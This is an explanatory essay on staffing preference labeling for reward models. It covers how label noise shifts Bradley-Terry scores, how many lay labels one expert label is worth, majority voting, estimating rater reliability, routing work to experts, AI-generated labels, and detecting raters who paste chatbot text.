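An experiment could test how much lay preferences depend on missing information. Lay readers would choose a text, read an expert's objection to it, and then choose again. Some of the objections should be false, to check whether readers are just deferring to the expert. If readers change their minds only when the objection is sound, the expert's choice is a better guide to what they want than their own first choice. If they understand a sound objection and still prefer the same text, the disagreement is a matter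 of taste, on which the expert has no special authority.

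## What expert labels are worth, and how to staff preference labeling

When lay readers prefer a different answer from experts because they missed a mistake, the expert's label is more accurate. How much more a developer should pay for it depends on how often lay raters are wrong and, even more, on whether they all make the same mistakes.

### How label errors reach the reward model

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

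P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the scores are equal, raters choose A half the time. They choose A 73% of the time if it is 1 point ahead and 88% of the time if it is 2 points ahead. Training finds the scores that best explain the raters' choices, so an answer that wins 73% of its comparisons with another ends up about 1 point ahead. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method without a separate reward model, uses the same formula.

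Now suppose that raters sometimes record the wrong choice by accident, at a rate ε that doesn't depend on what the answers say. According to *ROPO* (2024), a DPO model trained on enough of these labels learns the probability

P′ = P + (1 − 2P) × ε

If attentive raters would choose A 90% of the time, A should be 2.2 points ahead. When 40% of the labels flip, P′ is 58% and the lead shrinks to 0.3 points. A still leads, as it would at any error rate below 50%. But chance can easily hide such a small lead in a small sample, so the developer needs many more labels to detect it.

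Systematic errors are worse. In the earlier example of two medical answers, the physician's total was +1 in favor of the correct but clumsy answer, and the total for a lay rater who missed the other answer's mistake was −2. If we treat these totals as score gaps, physicians choose the correct answer 73% of the time, and lay raters who miss the mistake choose it 12% of the time. A reward model trained on the lay labels learns to score the wrong answer 2 points higher, and more labels only make this estimate more precise.

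Real rating errors seem to be partly systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that the choice of raters can change what a model learns, though it doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right.

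### How many lay labels one expert label replaces

For random errors, there is a simple estimate of what accuracy is worth. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted DPO to noisy labels and proved that the error of the trained model is at most proportional to

1 / (1 − 2ε) × √(d / n)

where n is the number of labels and d the number of parameters to learn. A rater's accuracy p is 1 − ε, so 1 − 2ε equals 2p − 1. To keep the bound the same when accuracy falls, n has to grow in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)². A label of accuracy p therefore carries information roughly proportional to (2p − 1)².

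This follows from scoring each correct label as +1 and each wrong one as −1. If p is the probability that a label is correct, the expected average score is 2p − 1, which is the signal. The random noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so when the signal is halved, it takes four times as many labels to get the same signal-to-noise ratio.

An expert who is right 85% of the time provides 0.7² = 0.49 units of information per label. A lay rater who is right 60% of the time provides 0.2² = 0.04, so one expert label is worth about 12 lay labels. If the lay rater is right 75% of the time, each lay label provides 0.5² = 0.25 units, and one expert label is worth about two lay labels.

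The last column of the table converts this into a break-even price, assuming a lay label costs $1.30. That estimate comes from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which divided the crowdworker costs of a 2022 project, at least $60,000, by the number of samples it collected. The estimate covers only the workers' pay.

| Lay accuracy | Lay labels worth one 85% expert label | Break-even price of the expert label |
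|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49 | $63.70 |
| 60% | 12 | $15.90 |
| 65% | 5.4 | $7.10 |
| 70% | 3.1 | $4.00 |
| 75% | 2.0 | $2.55 |
| 80% | 1.4 | $1.80 |

At ten comparisons an hour, the expert is worth up to about $159 an hour if lay raters are right 60% of the time, but only about $25 if they are right 75% of the time. A developer therefore needs to measure how accurate lay raters are on its own material before judging whether experts are too expensive.

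For medical answers, the study by Shekar and colleagues allows a rough guess at how many lay labels one expert label is worth. Its lay readers had a d′ of about 0.5 for detecting inaccurate answers. Given one accurate and one inaccurate answer, they should choose the accurate one about 64% of the time, so a label from an expert who is right 85% of the time is worth about six of theirs. This assumes that only accuracy influences the choice. Lay readers might do worse than chance on pairs where the inaccurate answer is easier to read.

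The formula fails for raters whose accuracy is below 50%. It gives a rater who is right 45% of the time the same value as one who is right 55% of the time, because reversing all of the first rater's answers would make 55% of them right. Developers don't know which labels to reverse, so in practice the first rater's labels do harm. The formula also assumes that one answer really is better, that a rater is equally accurate on every item, and that errors are independent of one another and of the text. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound is an upper limit under idealized conditions, and actual training may need more or fewer labels than the ratio suggests.

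The assumption that one answer is better fails for many comparisons. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. If they had to pick one of two answers, two independent experts with 85% accuracy would disagree on only about 25%. Part of the difference arises because MultiPref's raters could also declare a tie, but many of the comparisons probably had no single right answer, and it makes little sense to call a label for those 85% accurate.

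### What voting can and cannot fix

Developers can also have several lay raters judge the same comparison and take the majority answer. If five raters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

A majority vote of five raters who are each 75% accurate is 90% accurate, which is better than one expert at 85%. If the five raters are each 45% accurate, the vote's accuracy falls to 41%, because voting amplifies whatever tendency the raters have.

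Matching the expert on a single comparison takes a vote of about 25 raters who are each right 60% of the time, twice as many as the 12 in the table. The table assumes that the 12 lay labels go to different comparisons, so each one gives the model new information. Repeated votes on one comparison partly duplicate each other. By the (2p − 1)² rule, five labels at 60% on five comparisons are worth 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, but a five-person vote on one comparison, which is right 68% of the time, is worth only 0.13. For training, it is usually better to label more comparisons than to repeat the same ones. Voting makes more sense for test sets, where each answer has to be right.

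Majority voting also wastes information by counting careless and careful raters equally. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* by Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), the quality of a crowd is the average of (2p − 1)² over its members, where p is a member's probability of being right, and the number of votes needed per item is inversely proportional to that quality. Suppose every member of one crowd is right 70% of the time, while a second crowd is split evenly between people who guess and people who are right 90% of the time. Both crowds average 70%, but the first has a quality of 0.16 and the second 0.32. The second crowd therefore needs half as many votes per item, provided that the developer can work out who is guessing.

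When each rater's accuracy p is known, the best weight for their vote is log(p / (1 − p)). An expert with 85% accuracy then counts as much as 4.3 lay raters with 60% accuracy, so it takes five lay raters who agree to outvote the expert. If the lay raters are 75% accurate, two are enough.

These results assume that raters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that the more fluent answer hides a mistake in a quarter of all comparisons, and that lay raters are right about 30% of those and 70% of the rest. Their overall accuracy is still 60%, and a five-person vote raises it to 67%, almost the figure for independent errors. But on the comparisons with a hidden mistake, the vote lowers accuracy from 30% to 16%. With enough votes, overall accuracy would approach 75% and accuracy on the hidden mistakes would approach zero, so a model trained on the majority labels would learn more consistently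 to prefer fluent answers that hide mistakes.

Raters can share errors for reasons unrelated to subject knowledge. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had groups of three students label what restaurant reviews said about food, service, price and so on, and took the majority answer. Two students misread the instructions in the same way and marked every topic that a review didn't mention as "neutral". In a group with both of them, their mistake would have become the majority answer.

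Working conditions might have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that shared conditions could correlate raters' errors and so reduce the effective number of raters. By the standard formula, n raters with error correlation ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, five raters are worth about 2.8 and a hundred are worth about 4.8.

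### Finding accurate raters

Asking raters about their expertise is the easiest way to select them, but their answers may not predict how accurate they are. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to several people, to nobody in particular or to one specific person. The task did not involve detecting AI text, but like error detection it had right answers. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in "English language" averaged 68.5% correct, and those who did not averaged 69.0%. Local students, whom Hartmann chose for their good results in linguistics classes, averaged 80.8%, although nearly all spoke English as a second language.

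The label on the recruitment platform may be the problem. Hartmann intended "English language" to mean linguistics, but many people probably took it to mean that they were good at English. The students' lead is also uncertain, since there were only seven of them and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. The students also earned more, with 30 Swiss francs for about an hour's work compared with £15 an hour for the crowdworkers.

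Majority voting was more accurate than selecting the best participants. The majority vote of the students and self-declared experts was right 86.2% of the time. Hartmann dropped participants who did badly on four attention-check items and kept the better half of the rest, who averaged 78.5%. Even that figure is inflated, because Hartmann chose these people partly on the same answers used to calculate it. The vote of about ten people with 70% accuracy should have been right at least 90% of the time if their errors were independent, so many participants evidently made some of the same mistakes.

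A qualification test measures skill directly, but short tests are imprecise. On a test of 20 items with a pass mark of 16, a rater with a true accuracy of 60% passes 5% of the time, one with 75% passes 41% of the time, and one with 85% passes 83% of the time. This test excludes people who are close to guessing but can't reliably distinguish a fair rater from a good one. Separating raters with 75% accuracy from those with 85%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 170 items.

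Developers can collect that many answers gradually by hiding gold items, whose correct answers they know, among the ordinary work. If one item in 20 is gold, 3,400 ratings will include 170 of them. Hidden items also address Karger and colleagues' objection that passing an entrance exam does not guarantee that a worker will keep trying. They also show when a rater's standards change, a problem for which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

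Good gold items take work to produce. Donhauser and colleagues built a reference set for their reviews by having two experienced annotators independently label 924 sentences in five batches. After each batch, the annotators discussed their disagreements and clarified the instructions. For preference labels, a gold item could be a pair in which one answer has a confirmed substantive error. The wrong answer should be the more fluent one in many of these pairs, because otherwise a rater who looks only at style will pass. The errors should also come from current models, and developers need to replace items once raters begin to recognize them.

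Selecting better raters works better than paying the same raters more. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which higher pay made crowdworkers faster but no more accurate, and a bonus also failed to improve accuracy in the study by Jakesch and colleagues. More money can help if it attracts people who know the subject or pays for the time needed to check the text.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

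When gold items are scarce, developers can estimate each rater's reliability from how raters agree with one another. The classic method, by Dawid and Skene (1979), starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It calculates how often each rater matches those answers, then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to raters who matched more often. These two steps repeat until the results stop changing.

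This method works if the most common answer is usually right. Suppose that four lay raters regularly prefer fluent answers with hidden mistakes and one physician does not. The majority answer is then wrong, and because the physician keeps disagreeing with it, the method gives the physician a low reliability score. A few gold items with hidden mistakes would expose the problem.

Dawid and Skene's method also needs several labels per item. A newer one needs only one, as long as the developer knows who gave it. In *REALM* (2026), Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues train a language model and estimate the raters' reliability at the same time. They assume that a rater with reliability β gives the label y with probability

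β × (model's probability of y) + (1 − β) / K

where K is the number of possible labels. A rater with a β of 1 always follows the model's current view of the answer, and one with a β of 0 guesses. During training, raters whose labels fit the patterns in the rest of the data acquire a higher β and have more influence on the model.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labeled as personal attacks or not. They used only the labels of the 150 most accurate and the 150 least accurate workers, which made the differences between raters unusually large. With one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. With all the labels for each comment, REALM reached 93.5%, Dawid and Skene's method 91.6% and majority voting 84.9%. On a dataset labeled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

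Preference labels may be difficult for REALM because they usually have just two options. In that case, the formula gives a β of 0.8 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, but in simulations with one two-option task, the estimates for these raters were only 0.28 to 0.44. The raters were still ranked correctly, which is enough to decide whose work to check first but not to set exact weights. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested classification and multiple-choice questions, not comparisons of two answers. Like the older method, REALM cannot recognize an error that nearly everyone makes.

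### Dividing the work between lay raters and experts

The simplest options are to hire only lay raters or only experts. Lay raters are enough when an answer has to please ordinary users and contains nothing hard to check, such as a birthday message. In fields like medicine or tax law, where nearly every answer could contain an error that is hard to spot, it makes sense to use only experts. Most products receive both kinds of prompt, and the best way to combine raters depends partly on the budget.

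Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this tradeoff with simple classification tasks. In their main setup, an accurate label cost $1 and a weak label $0.10, in an invented currency. They trained Llama 3 8B on weak labels and then on accurate ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
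|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

On a small budget, cheap labels worked better because most of them were correct and the same money bought ten times as many. Once the model had learned what it could from them, accurate labels became the better purchase. At a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were cheap ones, but about half of the money went to accurate ones.

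The dollar amounts won't apply to preference labeling. The weak labels came from a small language model, whose mistakes may differ from those of lay raters, and the accurate labels were the tasks' official answers, which experts can't always supply. Larger models also needed fewer labels to do well, which would favor accurate labels at lower budgets.

Another way to combine raters is routing, in which lay raters label everything and experts see only the items where lay labels are likely to be wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comparisons contain a hidden mistake. Lay raters label 80% of the ordinary comparisons correctly and 35% of those with a hidden mistake, while experts label 85% of both kinds correctly. A lay label costs $1.30 and an expert label $15. These numbers are invented except for the lay price.

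| Design | Cost | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| All lay | $1,300 | 71% |
| All expert | $15,000 | 85% |
| Experts on 200 items, including all 200 with hidden mistakes | $4,300 | 81% |
| Experts on 200 items, including 100 with hidden mistakes | $4,300 | 76.5% |

Perfect routing achieves most of the improvement for less than a quarter of the extra cost. If routing finds only half of the hidden mistakes, the gain falls by nearly half, so the benefit depends on how well the method identifies difficult items.

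Sending experts only the items on which lay raters disagree will miss errors that no lay rater notices, because the raters then agree. These are the items where an expert is most useful. On 2,885 items in Jha's analysis, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. Jha's data don't show which group was right, but routing by lay disagreement would have sent none of the disputed items to an expert. Selecting pairs from closely matched models would not have found them either, since the crowd and the experts disagreed about equally often whether the two models were similar or far apart in quality.

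Routing by subject is a better start, with medical questions going to physicians and code to programmers. Developers should also send experts a random sample of the remaining items. The routing is good enough if experts overturn few of the lay labels in that sample. Otherwise, their corrections show which kinds of items the routing misses.

Software can help select which items people label. Miranda and colleagues collected MultiPref for a 2024 paper on routing items to people or to an AI rater. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels everything, and a reward model trained on those labels picks out the items the language model probably got wrong. People correct these, and the process repeats. The paper reports that this matches fully human labeling with much less human effort. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, however, buying accurate labels for the items the model was least confident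 about helped only at one budget, raising accuracy from 77% to 79%. A model that has learned to accept fluent mistakes will label them with high confidence, so a random sample is still necessary to catch them.

Developers can also split the judgment, with experts checking each answer for substantive errors and ordinary users saying which answer they would rather read. The textbook recommends something similar, with separate labels for style to counter the preference for long answers, and expert labels and fact-checking to counter the preference for fluent wrong ones. With this split, the developer decides openly how much an error should count against an answer, instead of leaving each rater to decide privately. It may also reduce the experts' work, because four answers to the same prompt need four checks for errors but six pairwise comparisons.

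This design works best for factual answers, where a physician can mark a wrong dose without deciding whether patients would like the tone. It fits some other tasks badly. Judging whether an answer leaves out something important involves both content and style, and depends on who is reading. A short story may contain nothing to check, and trained writers can contribute only their taste.

### AI labels and AI assistance for lay raters

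Language models now compete with lay raters on price. Banerjee and colleagues had one small model write pairs of answers and another choose the better one, at a total cost of 1 to 2 cents per pair. They trained three small open models on either these labels or existing human ones. For general helpfulness, the first few hundred dollars of AI labels produced most of their effect. Human labels gave better results only once spending reached $13,000, and only for two of the three models. For summaries of Reddit posts, human labels never matched the AI labels. One widely used human dataset also gave clearly worse results than another, even after cleaning.

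Banerjee and colleagues did not test expert labels or look for hidden errors. A third language model judged the results, and it may share the preferences of the model that supplied the labels. This is a real concern because all three language models in Jha's study agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. On items where crowdworkers and experts disagreed, one model agreed with the crowdworkers 46% of the time and with the experts 34%. These were fairly small open models, and the largest ones may behave differently. But if this is typical, AI labels can replace lay labels more easily than expert ones, which strengthens the case for spending the budget for human labels on experts.

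Banerjee and colleagues found no advantage in mixing human and AI labels in a single training run. Mallen and Belrose found that a mixture of labels helped, but their accurate labels were more reliable than Banerjee's human labels, and they trained the model on them last. A developer with a few expert labels should probably save them for a separate, later stage of training.

Lay raters can also do the labeling if they have help. An AI critique could point them to suspicious claims that they would never think to look up in a reference text. But they may simply accept what the AI suggests.

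*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested a simpler kind of help. In the study, 410 crowdworkers labeled the themes in quotes from community conversations, some with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 and some without. The suggestions didn't save time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though the longer times include an extra question about the suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions were generally more confident in their work, and their labels moved strongly towards the AI's. The language models' scores rose when they were graded against these labels.

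Themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so the shift doesn't show that the labels got worse. On a task with right answers, the shift could even help. In Hartmann's study, the best language model was right 94.5% of the time, more often than the human majority vote. But raters who see the same suggestion are no longer independent, which is a danger for preference labeling. If the suggestion is wrong, five raters may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like strong evidence.

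An AI critique that names a claim and quotes a source for it gives the rater more to judge than one that only says which answer is better. Developers can test whether raters use their own judgment by including false critiques among the gold items. Raters who accept the false critiques add little to the AI's own labels. Even a sound critique may not be enough if the rater needs medical training to understand the source, as with the emphysema question.

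### Checking whether raters use AI themselves

Detecting AI-written text is of little use for comparing two model outputs, but it can help a developer check the text raters submit, such as explanations of their choices, corrected answers or example answers for training. If a rater copies these from a chatbot, the developer pays human rates for AI work. The rater's labels may also come from the chatbot, and if many raters use the same one, their errors will no longer be independent.

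Gold items are poor protection against raters who copy a chatbot's answers, because a good chatbot may answer them correctly. In Hartmann's study, a participant who copied the best model's answers would have outscored every other human except one. A choice between two answers has no writing style to examine, so the written explanation may be the only evidence of who did the work.

Russell and colleagues paid their raters $2 per article, or about $15 to $30 an hour. The whole project cost about $4,900 for 1,740 judgments, or $2.80 each. They also ran automatic detectors on the same 300 articles. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors, and the Pangram version in the table was built to catch text altered to seem human.

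| Checker | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Rater pay per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five frequent users, majority vote | 99.3% | 0% | $10 |
| One frequent user, on average | 86.9% | 5.6% | $2 |
| Pangram | 99.3% | 2.7% | none |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% | none |

The panel caught AI text as well as the best software did and never labeled human text as AI, but a single rater missed more AI text than Pangram and mislabeled more human text. GPTZero did well on ordinary AI articles but caught only 46.7% of those o1-pro had written to seem human.

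A newer test suggests that the software still works on current models. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the June 2026 versions of the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words written by people or by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%, mostly fiction. The detectors missed at most 1% of the AI passages written from a short, plain prompt. They missed 10 to 18% of those in which the model imitated a particular author from five samples, and 24 to 29% when the imitated writing was scientific.

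When raters paste in a chatbot's reply to save time, the text will mostly resemble the output of a plain prompt, so software should catch nearly all of these raters if their texts are long enough. A determined rater could give the chatbot samples of their own writing and escape detection more often. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or manual editing.

Even low false positive rates matter when most raters are honest. If 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, one frequent user with the average rates in the table would correctly flag 87 texts and wrongly flag 50. A panel of five would avoid most of these false accusations, but having it read all 1,000 texts would cost $10,000. It makes more sense to run software on every text and have the panel read only the texts it flags. If it flags about 100, the panel would cost about $1,000. Zero false positives in 495 passages is compatible with a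 true rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean around five false accusations among the 900 honest texts.

The main practical obstacle is that a two-sentence explanation is too short to judge reliably, so developers should pool many explanations by the same rater before testing them. Developers also can't tell from a flag what the rater used AI for. Someone who writes in a second language may have made the judgment alone and asked a chatbot to fix the grammar. Before withholding pay, the developer could ask the rater to explain a few recent choices in a live conversation, to check whether the rater understood the answers.
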